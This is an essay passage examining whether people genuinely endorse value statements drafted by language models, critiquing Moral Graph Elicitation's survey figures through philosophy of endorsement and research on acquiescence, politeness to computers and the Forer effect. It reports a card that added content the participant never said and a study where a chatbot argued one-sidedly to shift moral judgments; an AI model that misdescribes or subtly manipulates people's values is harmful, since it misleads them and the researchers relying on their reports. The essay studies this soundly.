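# Measuring whether people reflectively endorse values drafted with a language model

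## How a language model drafts a person's values, and the question this raises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can interview people about what matters to them and write down the result. Researchers have used them this way to gather public views on how AI should behave and to build profiles of individual users. The interviews often produce a value statement, which is a short text, drafted wholly or partly by the model, that describes what a person cares about when making a certain kind of choice. The researchers then have to find out whether the value is really the person's own.

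People who answer "agree" on a questionnaire about values a language model drafted for them may be expressing either considered endorsement or polite agreement. Considered endorsement means accepting a value as one's own after weighing it, with an understanding of what it implies and a real chance to reject it. Polite agreement means saying yes without holding the value, out of courtesy, deference, low effort or a liking for the wording.

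An early study, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), illustrates the difficulty. It introduced Moral Graph Elicitation, a method meant to produce a body of values that a large and divided public would recognise as its own and that a developer could use to train a chatbot. OpenAI funded the work. The team tried the method on 500 Americans, recruited through the survey platform Prolific to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation.

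### From an opening reply to a card

Each participant began by picking one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent whose ten-year-old plays on the computer and refuses to do homework asks how to make the child behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant wrote what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 then continued the conversation.

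Most people, when asked about their values, offer goals, rules or slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues did not want to record those opening replies as values, so they worked from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, a person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, which is only a practical criterion, and wants it to allow the intimacy they treasure in a friendship, which is a value.

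To record such criteria, the team asked what a person pays attention to when choosing. It calls each answer an "attentional policy", and it counts a policy as "constitutive" when attending to that thing is part of living well for that person, not just a means to an end. A value is a set of constitutive policies that go together in some kind of choice. On this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person watches for phrasings that could mislead, another for the limits of the evidence, and a third for a bodily sense of whether the words are true.

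To turn a slogan into a list of criteria, the chatbot could ask what the participant attends to in similar choices, or what good thing a rule is meant to protect. If that failed, it could ask for a story from the participant's own life or about someone they admire. Its instructions then required a check that the criteria were not merely instrumental. A separate prompt turned the list into a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence instruction and the criteria. Of the participants, 97% received a card, and they could ask for changes until it satisfied them.

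Klingefjord and colleagues print one of these conversations in full. The participant, a Christian, had picked the abortion question and first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said that her faith had since matured. The chatbot asked what she attends to now, and she mentioned how others would feel, how scared and worried she had been, and the Bible as a guide. The chatbot then produced a card.

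| Part of the card | Wording, slightly shortened | Nearest thing the participant had said |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Religious Adherence | She had talked about faith and Scripture, not adherence |
| Instruction | ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs | ChatGPT should tell the girl not to have an abortion |
| Criterion | Situations where the user's beliefs guide decisions | The Bible offers guidance for just about any circumstance |
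| Criterion | Feelings of loyalty and blessing | She had felt scared and worried |
| Criterion | Actions in line with those beliefs | She agreed, when asked, that the Bible helps her be more aligned in her values |
| Criterion | Consequences of not adhering | In college she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions |

The card is recognisably about her, but much of it is the model's work. It mentions loyalty and blessing, which nobody in the conversation had brought up, and omits her remark about considering how others would feel. Its instruction also covers every religion, which she noticed. When the chatbot asked whether the card was accurate, she wrote "Yes exactly", but explained that it held only for Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card would not guide conversations with all users,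 although the project hoped to tune one model for everybody. This time she said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot narrowed the question to her own dealings with ChatGPT, and she replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians". It then thanked her and ended the interview, and her reservation was never added to the card.

The team presents this exchange as a success because the participant began with the reply its software rated most ideological on the abortion question and ended with a list of personal criteria. That description is fair, but the participant also said yes to the text, then no, then yes to a narrower question about it, while the text stayed the same. The participant's objection was to the card's description. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told listeners to ignore a card's title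 and description, which are "generated, not super important", and to look at the criteria.

Some people did not see the card that the model had written from their own interview. To avoid duplicates, the software first searched for an earlier card with the same meaning, and if a prompt found a match, the participant saw that card instead. When the team asked about these substitutions, 95% of participants felt that the card represented them well. This could mean that the matching was very good or that people readily accept a card that comes close.

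### Votes on which value is wiser

After the interview, participants compared values that other people had articulated. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value can replace the old one by making clear what mattered in it or by balancing it against something else important. Few people could apply that definition without preparation, so GPT-4 wrote short first-person stories about someone who moves from one value to the other.

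In one story, the narrator used to force himself through routines and felt exhausted. Then he talked with a friend about astronomy, found himself reading about it for hours, and concluded that curiosity achieves what discipline was meant to achieve. Each participant read three such stories, which the software picked for their closeness to the participant's own card, and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser. Where most voters agreed, the team drew an arrow from one value to the other. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The team ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm from web search, which raises a value's score when it beats another value that has itself beaten others.

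*OpenAI x DFT*, the team's earlier account of the same run, reports that only two of 71 candidate arrows failed because voters disagreed about the direction. The team takes this as a sign that Americans differ less about values than about slogans. But the prompts had GPT-4 make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and voters who accept any well-told story would also rarely disagree, unless GPT-4 had written the opposite story equally often. The team lists as a limitation that it does not know how far a convincing story can sway a participant.

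### What participants reported

The process took a median of 15 minutes and ended with a short survey on a five-point scale. The team counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. One question read: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The team adds in *OpenAI x DFT* that 71% found the process had clarified their own thinking.

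The team also showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. Since the question needed the finished graph, participants probably answered it some time after the interview. But it was a question about rank, and a person can think a card is fairly placed without thinking that it captures what she values. The paper's abstract describes the 89% as participants calling the whole graph fair, and an appendix describes it as people with lower-ranked values endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. Those are different attitudes, and the main text's wording, about a fair position, is the safest guide because it comes with an account of what participants saw.

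### Why the figures leave the matter open

Except for the fairness question, participants gave their answers at the end of one short sitting, about wording a model had just written. The main survey question also covers both the values a participant submitted and the values she voted for, so a yes may refer to either. These numbers don't distinguish a participant who had thought carefully about her card from one who found it pleasant and close enough.

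There is some evidence that the high ratings are not simply what Prolific participants give any exercise of this sort. The team ran two comparison studies, each with 300 participants, on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short comments and vote on one another's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the team compared. But the comparison cannot show that the cards were responsible. The interview also gave people 15 minutes of individual attention from a chatbot that thanked them repeatedly and asked about their lives, and people may have been rating that. One reader of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, asked whether the team had data on how its results changed when it altered the process. An experiment that kept the same interview but changed the card at the end would be a much better test of whether the cards affect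 the ratings.

Another of the team's findings has the same weakness. The team used a prompt to grade how ideological each opening reply was, and found no relation between that grade and how well people felt their values expressed what they care about. Klingefjord and colleagues infer that the interview reaches something personal even in people who start with slogans. That may be so, but people would also be equally satisfied if they were just generally agreeable. A card that replaces "abortion is murder" with "religious adherence" differs a lot from the original reply, so one might expect at least a few more complaints from the people whose words changed most.

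The most telling result comes from a step the team added to test whether the cards apply beyond the situation they came from. Participants saw a handful of cards, some from interviews about their own scenario and some from interviews about the other two, and marked those they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. The team interprets the similar rates as a sign that the values are general, so that a value articulated about homework can also be a good guide to a conversation about abortion. But the rates would also be similar if participants were not discriminating between the cards.

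Participants left more than 60% of the cards unmarked, so they were not accepting everything they saw. But the software had taken 24 popular or recent cards and shown only the six closest to the participant's own value, which removed most of the cards that a careful reader would have rejected at once. The step also had no decoy, a statement that does not come from the participant and that researchers include to test how readily the participant accepts anything. Without one, the near-identical percentages cannot show whether participants held broad values or read the cards shallowly.

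The worry about shallow reading is plausible. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) describes a web survey of 1,800 participants in which chatbots probed for detail and categorized open answers during the conversation. The chatbots did moderately well, but tended slightly to assign categories that did not fit. Sepulvado attributes this error to acquiescence, the habit of saying yes regardless of content.

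### Later work

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include members of the original team, warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* that once a model has talked with someone at length, it becomes hard to separate what the person would have reported unprompted from what the model suggested and the person accepted. The person's satisfaction may then reflect good elicitation or subtle manipulation, with "no clear way to tell the difference". They criticize methods that record values as free text on these grounds, and present structured cards as the better alternative. The structure helps filter out slogans, but it doesn't help establish whether the content came from the person or the model, as the loyalty and blessing on the card above show.

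In that paper, their evidence for the method is still the run with 500 Americans, and they leave open whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations. The team had meanwhile turned to training. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes the next step as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning a model on it, with crowd workers judging the model.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) also uses an interview. An AI agent interviewed each participant and then argued on that person's behalf in a discussion about how to divide an AI safety budget. The 746 participants also tried joining the discussion themselves and giving their input to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single system and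 direct participation in reported satisfaction, and 82% of the gap in fairness. Here too, participants were rating the process, and they could be satisfied with an agent that had misunderstood them.

In a preliminary experiment for the same study, Anthis and colleagues had agents draft policies in ordinary prose on behalf of simulated people, in 1,000 discussions. The simulated people were so easily satisfied, and the agents agreed so quickly, that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Lasting disagreement appeared only after they switched to budgets, where more for one priority means less for another. Language models played all the parts, so the result does not carry over directly to human participants. Still, it is a reason to be wary of fluent, general prose, which gives a reader very little to object to.

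### Values, judgments and four kinds of measure

A values card should describe something the participant already cared about. But a conversation with a language model can also end in a revised judgment, a moral verdict that the person changed during or after the exchange. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were and then discussed them with a chatbot. Regardless of the merits of the case, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint of the scale, for severity if it was below, and for one or the other at random if it was at the midpoint.

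The two outcomes, a value statement and a revised judgment, can go wrong in different ways. A value statement can misdescribe the person, but it can be checked against the interview transcript. A revised judgment can be compared with the person's rating from before the conversation, but she may have changed it for reasons she wouldn't stand by once she knew how the conversation worked. In practice, the two outcomes can overlap. If 71% of participants left Moral Graph Elicitation with clearer ideas than they had at the start, some of the values on their cards may have formed during the interview, and agreeing with such a card is partly agreeing with a change. Philosophers have argued at length about what makes a value one's own in that situation.

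Researchers have four kinds of measure to work with:

- An immediate rating is a scale answer about the statement, given in the session that produced it, like the survey question above.
- A choice among alternatives has participants compare their own statement with others, ideally without knowing the source of each; in *AI and My Values* (2026), for instance, people rated four unlabelled AI-written responses by how much each was "like me".
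- Delayed re-endorsement means putting the same statement or judgment to the person again days or weeks later.
- Legibility is how well an outsider who has only the statement can tell what it means and what it implies in new cases.

Legibility matters a great deal for a method like Moral Graph Elicitation, because the plan was for human raters or another model to judge a chatbot's answers by the cards. A rater using the "Religious Adherence" card to judge an answer to a Muslim user's question could not know that the woman whose value it describes had refused to let it apply in that case.

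## What it is to endorse a value on reflection

The woman who wrote "Yes exactly" about her "Religious Adherence" card, and then refused to let it cover other faiths, had agreed with the card's text. Whether she had endorsed a value depends on what endorsement is, and philosophers disagree about that. The main accounts were developed to explain what makes a desire a person's own, or what gives a moral verdict its authority, rather than to interpret surveys. But each gives a condition that a value on a card would have to meet to count as endorsed.

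### Wanting the value to move you

People have desires about their own desires, and Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, uses this fact to explain what makes a desire a person's own. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. If he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that the craving moved him against his will. Applied to values, this means that a person endorses a value if she wants it to be what moves her when she chooses.

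Wanting to have a desire is not enough to meet this standard. Frankfurt also describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but does not want to take it and may have no desire for it at all. Similarly, someone who says "yes" to a card about following curiosity instead of discipline may be expressing a wish to have that value, because she likes the idea of being a curious person.

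The standard objection is a regress. Watson points out in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just another desire. If a craving needs backing from a higher desire before it counts as the person's own, the higher desire seems to need backing too, and so on. Frankfurt had foreseen this and answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no further question. Watson finds this arbitrary, and adds that if commitment is what makes a desire the person's own, the levels of desire are not. Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction and to wholeheartedness (1987), which means roughly that the person is undivided about the desire she sides with. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, grants that these ideas stop the regress, but argues that identification is too strong a criterion of personhood and satisfaction too weak.

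Another objection is that a contented victim of manipulation can meet Frankfurt's condition, because it doesn't depend on where a desire came from. Frankfurt imagines an addict who is delighted with his addiction, and in a footnote he supposes that somebody else deliberately caused it. He concludes that the addict and that other person may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot talked a person into a value and into being glad of it, the value would be hers. Frankfurt also allows people to form second-order volitions without serious thought, so a person can meet his condition for owning a value with very little reflection.

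Watson's alternative is that a person's values are the principles and ends she would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. She usually reaches them by asking what is most worth doing rather than by inspecting her desires. Upbringing alone does not make something a value, since someone raised to think divorce wicked may still shrink from it after she stops seeing any reason to stay married. Watson also holds that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act when the occasion arose, that would count against her holding it.

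### Surviving scrutiny

Korsgaard (1996), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is really a reason to act. The impulse is a reason if it survives this scrutiny, and Korsgaard calls surviving it "reflective success". The person checks the impulse against her practical identity, the description under which she values herself, such as Christian, friend or citizen. She asks whether someone with that identity could make it a law to act on this impulse. If not, she has to reject it, and the rejection creates an obligation. People express such obligations when they say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that".

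A person endorses an act together with its reason. In an example Korsgaard takes from Plato, refusing to return a weapon is wrong if you refuse because you want it for yourself, but right if you refuse because its owner has gone mad and may hurt someone. The "Religious Adherence" card got the woman's reason wrong. She was willing to help a Christian follow the Bible because she thinks the Bible is true, but the card's instruction was to help users adhere to their own beliefs, whatever those are. Both reasons lead to the same act when the user is a Christian, which helps to explain how she could write "Yes exactly" and object in the same reply.

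Korsgaard also describes a lawyer who learns where her disapproval comes from. The lawyer finds a dead client's newer will, which takes his money away from medical research and leaves it to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could suppress the will, and knows she would disapprove of herself if she did. But she has read the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume and accepts his theory that people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts generally harm the system of justice. Her act would stay secret and harm nothing, so her disapproval looks ill-founded to her, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

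She may still feel so much self-hatred at the thought of interfering with the will that she leaves it alone. For Korsgaard that would be a failure, because the feeling would control her without her accepting its claim on her. So a strong feeling that a value is right does not amount to endorsing it. Hume expected the moral sense to grow stronger when people examined its origins. Learning where an attitude comes from can strengthen or dissolve it, so a researcher can learn something from seeing which happens.

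The regress can arise here too, since the lawyer could also ask why usefulness should matter. Korsgaard answers that a person's practical identity ends the questions, but concedes that this does not settle which identity the person should have. She then argues that everyone must value humanity as such, which rules out some identities but leaves a great many. If a skilled manipulator had shaped a person's idea of who they are, they could still endorse whatever values fit that idea.

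Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self must decide anything when it could simply watch. A survey participant may likewise read the card stating her drafted value with interest but take no position on it, and a five-point scale will still produce a rating.

### Judging under good conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951), the political philosopher John Rawls was looking for moral verdicts reliable enough to test ethical principles against. He called them considered judgments and set seven conditions:

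- The judge is safe from any foreseeable consequences of the verdict.
- She does not stand to gain from it.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind.
- She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- She feels certain of the verdict.
- The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges give the same one in similar cases at other times and places.
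- It is intuitive, meaning that she did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle.

A fifteen-minute conversation with a chatbot meets only some of these conditions. In Moral Graph Elicitation, participants started from an imagined user's problem, although asking for a personal story brought some of them closer to a real one. The stability condition also needs adapting. Rawls wanted different judges to agree, but people can differ about personal values without any of them being confused. Stability here should mean that the same person decides the same way from one day to the next.

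Rawls also required that a judgment be intuitive, meaning that the person did not reach it by applying a principle, because a judgment reached that way cannot be evidence for the principle. Similarly, a participant who judges new cases with her card in front of her may only be applying what it says, in which case her judgments are not evidence that she endorses it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), Rawls later described something close to what happens in an interview. A person who sees an appealing account of her own sense of justice may well change her judgments to fit it, especially if she can explain why her earlier judgments went wrong. Rawls does not regard this as contamination, because he thinks the best account of her sense of justice is the one that matches her judgments in "reflective equilibrium". She reaches this state after weighing various accounts and either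 revising her judgments to fit one of them or keeping her original convictions.

In the modest version of reflective equilibrium, a person considers only accounts close to what she already thinks. In the demanding version, she considers every plausible account and all the arguments for each. Rawls admits nobody can do this, so he settles for comparing the main traditions. A person who sees a single card about herself has not been given even a small set of accounts to compare.

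Rawls himself raises the main difficulty and leaves it open. The view a person settles on may depend on where she began and on the course her reflection took. Two chatbots might lead the same person to two different cards, each of which fits the judgments she has revised along the way. Her endorsement of either card would then reflect the chatbot's influence as much as her own values.

### Accepting how the value came about

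Christman (2004), in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, includes a value's history in the condition for its being a person's own. On this account, a value is her own if she is a competent decision-maker and would not feel deeply alienated from it when she reflected on it in light of how it developed. Alienation here means disliking the value, feeling it as an outside constraint, and wanting to be rid of it, so mild regret does not count.

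Christman gives the example of a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has repressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, the cause is not her own. Her reflection must also be free of anything that guarantees its result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves no room for questions. This requirement means that endorsement does not count when it comes from contented victims whose manipulator has also tampered with their ability to reflect.

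Critics object that historical accounts require a person's values to have formed without outside influence, which nobody's have. People get their values from parents, teachers, friends and books, often without noticing. Christman replies that the condition concerns the person's attitude to the value, given its history, and does not require her to approve of that history. Someone can think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out.

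An earlier version of Christman's account was more vulnerable to the complaint. As Mele quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, that version requires that the person did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. A participant who would have objected to a chatbot's tactics at the time could not then claim the resulting judgment as her own, even if she now thought it correct. The 2004 version lets her claim it. But Christman also admits that everyone's self-reflection is systematically distorted, so someone still has to decide how much distortion is too much.

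People can also be wrong about themselves when they reflect. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue while still married to someone else. When Jude reflects, he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for her, but his jealousy shows otherwise. Reflection can do damage as well. A wife who announces that she has been re-examining her commitment to her marriage may shake the marriage, even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever. Repeatedly asking study participants whether a value is really theirs might do similar damage.

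Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* makes a related criticism, that accounts based on second-order desires, on taking something as a reason, or on the absence of alienation all have trouble with people whose alienation is itself authentic. Killmister proposes separating two forms of endorsement that both contribute to autonomy. If that is right, a participant may be uncomfortable with her card even though it describes her accurately.

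### Whether a draft has anything to be faithful to

All of this assumes that the person has a value to examine. Klingefjord and colleagues took their definition of values from Charles Taylor, who also held that putting a value into words partly changes it. In *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor (1976) describes a man who struggles with overeating and sees the struggle as a matter of dignity and degradation. Someone persuades him that it is really about cholesterol, health and getting the most satisfaction overall. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but his motivation is now of a different kind, and he experiences the struggle differently.

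Taylor holds that descriptions of what matters to us can be more or less truthful, and that some are self-deluding. They have to be faithful to a largely inarticulate sense of what is important, which becomes clearer or more obscure as we put it into words. He makes the same point more briefly in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), where he says that people can achieve lucidity about themselves, but that doing so changes what they know.

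In *The construction of preference*, Paul Slovic (1995) draws a more radical conclusion from psychological experiments, that people often construct their preferences while a researcher is eliciting them. In work he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, many people preferred a bet with a good chance of a small prize to a bet with a small chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Logically, choosing and pricing should have ranked the bets in the same order. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the procedure used to elicit them.

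On one view, the participant had no prior value definite enough for a drafted card to get right or wrong. The question "Does this card represent you well?" then has no correct answer until she gives one. Researchers can still examine whether she adopted or declined the card freely and with understanding, but they cannot check her answer against a value she already held.

The other answer is that a prior value exists but is incomplete. It may be Taylor's inarticulate sense, or a settled pattern in what the person notices and refuses. The constructed-preference research offers some support for this. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to baseline, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They infer that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without being bound by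 them in later decisions. But preferences can return to a baseline only if one existed before the decision. The researchers also measured the baseline by asking people questions, so it does not show the underlying preference directly, but it was more stable than the shift.

The two answers probably fit different parts of the same card. The woman refused to encourage other faiths however the chatbot put the question, so a card without that refusal was inaccurate under any theory of constructed preferences. But she may have had no view about whether she attends to "feelings of loyalty and blessing" until the card mentioned them, in which case the only question is whether she adopts the idea. Researchers can therefore ask about accuracy where the transcript contains a firm statement, and about adoption where it doesn't.

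### Three people who say yes

Suppose a participant says the model expressed her value better than she could have. On Taylor's view, a good articulation does exactly this, and it is no objection that the words came from elsewhere. People learn most of their moral vocabulary from others. Frankfurt, Korsgaard and Christman could all accept her endorsement, since she knows that the model wrote the card and may well want to live by it.

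But Taylor also warns that it is much easier to adopt the phrases used by people around us than to examine our own sense of things, and a language model can produce any number of such phrases. It would be evidence of her endorsement if she could say what her own wording had missed, or point to a phrase in the new version that is still slightly off. If she only admires the prose, her wish is like the doctor's.

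If a chatbot argues someone into a new view and she keeps it, she meets Frankfurt's condition as long as she wants to be moved by that view. Rawls's account also allows for her change of mind, because changing a judgment in response to an appealing account is part of reaching equilibrium. But Rawls also asks that she hear the other side, and in the study where the chatbot argued against each participant's own rating, it had instructions to argue in only one direction.

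Whether she meets Christman's condition depends on what she would think if she learned of those instructions. She might decide that the arguments are good regardless of who gave them or why. She might also reflect that the chatbot would have argued the opposite had her first answer been different, so she heard only a selection of the arguments. Both reactions are reasonable, but only the second gives her grounds to withdraw her endorsement. Keeping her view, as some persuaded people do, does not show which reaction she would have.

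The hardest case is the person who agrees with a value because the text sounds wise. She could meet Frankfurt's condition on a whim, since he sets no standard for the grounds of a second-order volition. She fails Korsgaard's condition because she has not asked whether the value gives her a reason to act, and she fails Watson's if the value never inclines her to act.

Christman's condition is surprisingly weak here, because someone who agrees with a statement only politely can meet it. If she learns that the model wrote the text to appeal to almost anyone, she may go on agreeing. Alienation in Christman's sense involves dislike and a wish to be rid of the thing, and she doesn't care enough about the statement to feel either. A researcher who asks only whether people withdraw their agreement when they learn how the text was written will therefore count some indifferent people as committed.

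### Signs that a researcher could observe

None of these conditions is directly visible, but each has consequences for what a person will do when someone gives her the chance. Five of them are within reach of a study:

- Readiness to reject. Someone who has weighed a value should be willing to turn down a statement that misdescribes it, even a well-written one. The test should be of the wording and its implications, and should not require her to be able to give up the commitment itself. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons*, Christman's later book, some commitments define people so completely that demanding an ability to reject them would be unrealistic.
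- Discrimination from rivals. Taylor argues that nobody understands courage without knowing what cowardice is, and the same goes for other terms of worth. A person who holds a value should be able to tell it from its neighbours and say what she would be giving up by choosing one of them. Someone who likes the sound of a card will probably like the sound of the next one too.
- Stability. If the value was more than a product of the session, she should accept it again later. A change of mind is weaker evidence against her than it seems, because Taylor holds that even our deepest evaluations are always open to revision. It matters whether she can give a reason for the change.
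- Survival of knowledge of origin. She should still accept the value after learning how the model produced the wording and what it added, which is what a disclosure test tells her. Because indifferent people can pass as well, this sign carries weight only for someone who has shown elsewhere that she cares about the answer.
- Effect on choice. The value should make a difference to what she picks, ideally in a new case and without the card in view. Failure to act on it is not conclusive, since the unwilling addict sincerely sides with abstaining and takes the drug anyway. But if a value never shows up in any of her choices, even the easy ones, it is hard to see what she has endorsed.

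## Why people say yes to statements that are not theirs

A participant can accept a card that does not express her values out of courtesy or through misrecognition. A courteous participant knows the text is wrong but lets it pass because objecting seems rude or tiresome. In misrecognition, she sincerely believes the text describes her. These problems need different remedies, because a private form makes it easier for a courteous participant to object but does not help someone who believes the text is hers.

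Most of the evidence comes from experiments that did not involve drafting values, so the results may not fully apply to a card about one's own life.

### Agreeing with any statement

People sometimes agree with a statement for reasons that have little to do with what it says. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* finds that acquiescence, the habit of saying yes to anything, can distort estimates of how many people hold a belief and the correlations calculated from the answers. If "yes" counts as a high score on every question, people who say yes to everything will make unrelated questions look connected. In a survey like the one that followed Moral Graph Elicitation, the same people could raise the scores for feeling represented, learning about others' values and respecting the other participants.

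Researchers can detect the habit of agreeing regardless of content by reversing a statement. Suppose a researcher asks a random half of the participants whether a card captures what they care about, and the other half whether it misses what they care about. If everyone answered based on content, the two rates of agreement would add up to at most 100%. If 89% agree that the card captures what they care about and 30% agree that it misses what they care about, the total is 119%, so at least 19% of people, give or take sampling error, would agree with either version.

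A hurried reader of a reversed statement can skip over the word "misses" and look acquiescent when she has only misread it. Values are also hard to reverse. Hardly anyone would accept a card in favour of disloyalty, so rejecting one shows very little. Curiosity and discipline are not true opposites, since a person can consistently value both. A reversed card works better when it contains a trade-off, such as putting discipline ahead of curiosity when the two conflict, because nobody can consistently accept both that card and one with the opposite order.

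A simpler remedy is to stop asking people whether they agree. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, 2005) describes more than five decades of research on how acquiescence distorts agree/disagree answers. A construct-specific question instead offers answers in terms of what the researcher wants to measure. For a card, the question could be how much of it applies to the participant, with answers from "none of it" to "all of it". Participants can then no longer just say "yes", although someone who wants to please can still pick the top answer.

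Low effort probably explains part of the habit. Participants who want to finish quickly may settle for "agree" because it is usually an acceptable answer. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* considers this explanation for an apparent link between education and acquiescence, since people who misreport their degrees to a survey company may also be careless with other questions.

The wording of a question can also influence people's answers. YouGov, a polling company, tested different wordings of a question about whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights. A version that leaned towards leaving moved the result by 18 points from the neutral version, and one that leaned towards staying moved it by 13. When a chatbot presents a card and asks "Does this capture it?", the wording also suggests that the expected answer is yes.

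### Being polite to a machine

People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people treat computers the same way. In the first of two studies, 30 people worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated it on the same machine, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave more favourable ratings, and their ratings were more alike. The result held in a second study, with 30 people and voice-based computers.

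The computer had acted as a tutor. It presented facts about American life, set a test and then praised its own teaching, so the polite answer was obvious. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Nass explains that the team chose expert users because they would think it unreasonable to be polite to a computer. The experts were polite anyway, and adamantly denied it. Their leniency therefore doesn't fit neatly under courtesy, which requires knowing that one's answer is too kind. Researchers also cannot detect it by asking participants whether they were being polite.

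The effect may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based study with 132 people, using the original scripts but omitting the paper questionnaire. In the original, people who answered on the same computer averaged 5.6 on an index of 21 ratings, while those who answered on another computer averaged 4.5. In the replication, both groups averaged 5.7. The replication is much stronger evidence about desktop computers because the original had only ten people in each group.

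Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to new machines and stop as they get used to them. But Heyselaar also notes that people now assume computers share data, so participants may have been polite on both computers. The scores fit that suggestion, since both groups rated the tutor about as highly as the polite group did in the original study. However, comparing averages across three decades and two countries provides only weak evidence, and the simplest explanation is that nobody was being polite.

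Chatbots differ from desktop computers. Nass lists features that should trigger politeness, including language, sustained interaction, attention to the user and a role that people usually fill. A language model that interviews someone about her faith has all of these. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the older theory will hold for chatbots despite the failed replication, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues. However, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to appease or engage an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. So even if people are polite to chatbots, they may be more honest with them than with a person.

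What is known about language-model interviewers bears on this only indirectly:

- In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew they were talking to a machine rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear and impartial. These ratings could reflect good interviewing or the respondents' own good manners.
- *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites work by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to more conversational chatbots, but also gave slightly more answers that put themselves in a good light.
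- According to research reviewed in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), people become less polite to an AI as an interaction goes on, and the decline is faster than between humans. That might make them franker by the time they see a card, but curt phrasing and honest ratings are not the same thing.

None of these studies repeats the key comparison from the 1999 study. A researcher could do so by having the chatbot ask some participants about the card it had just written, and asking the rest the same question on a plain form from someone else. If both groups gave the same ratings, politeness to the chatbot would be unlikely to explain them. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the chatbot itself asked whether the card was accurate, which is the arrangement most likely to produce polite answers.

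### Statements that fit almost everyone

Participants can agree with a text they don't believe out of politeness or acquiescence. They can also agree sincerely because the text is true of nearly everybody. Forer (1949) demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* with 39 students in an introductory psychology class. The students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later they received identical typed personality sketches, each labeled with the student's own name. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements in the sketch from an astrology book sold at a newsstand.

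Before they knew this, the students rated the questionnaire and the sketch from 0 to 5, then marked each statement true, false or uncertain. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5, and 34 rated the sketch 4 or 5. Dickson and Kelly's *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* gives the sketch's average rating as 4.3. The Barnum effect is another name for the Forer effect.

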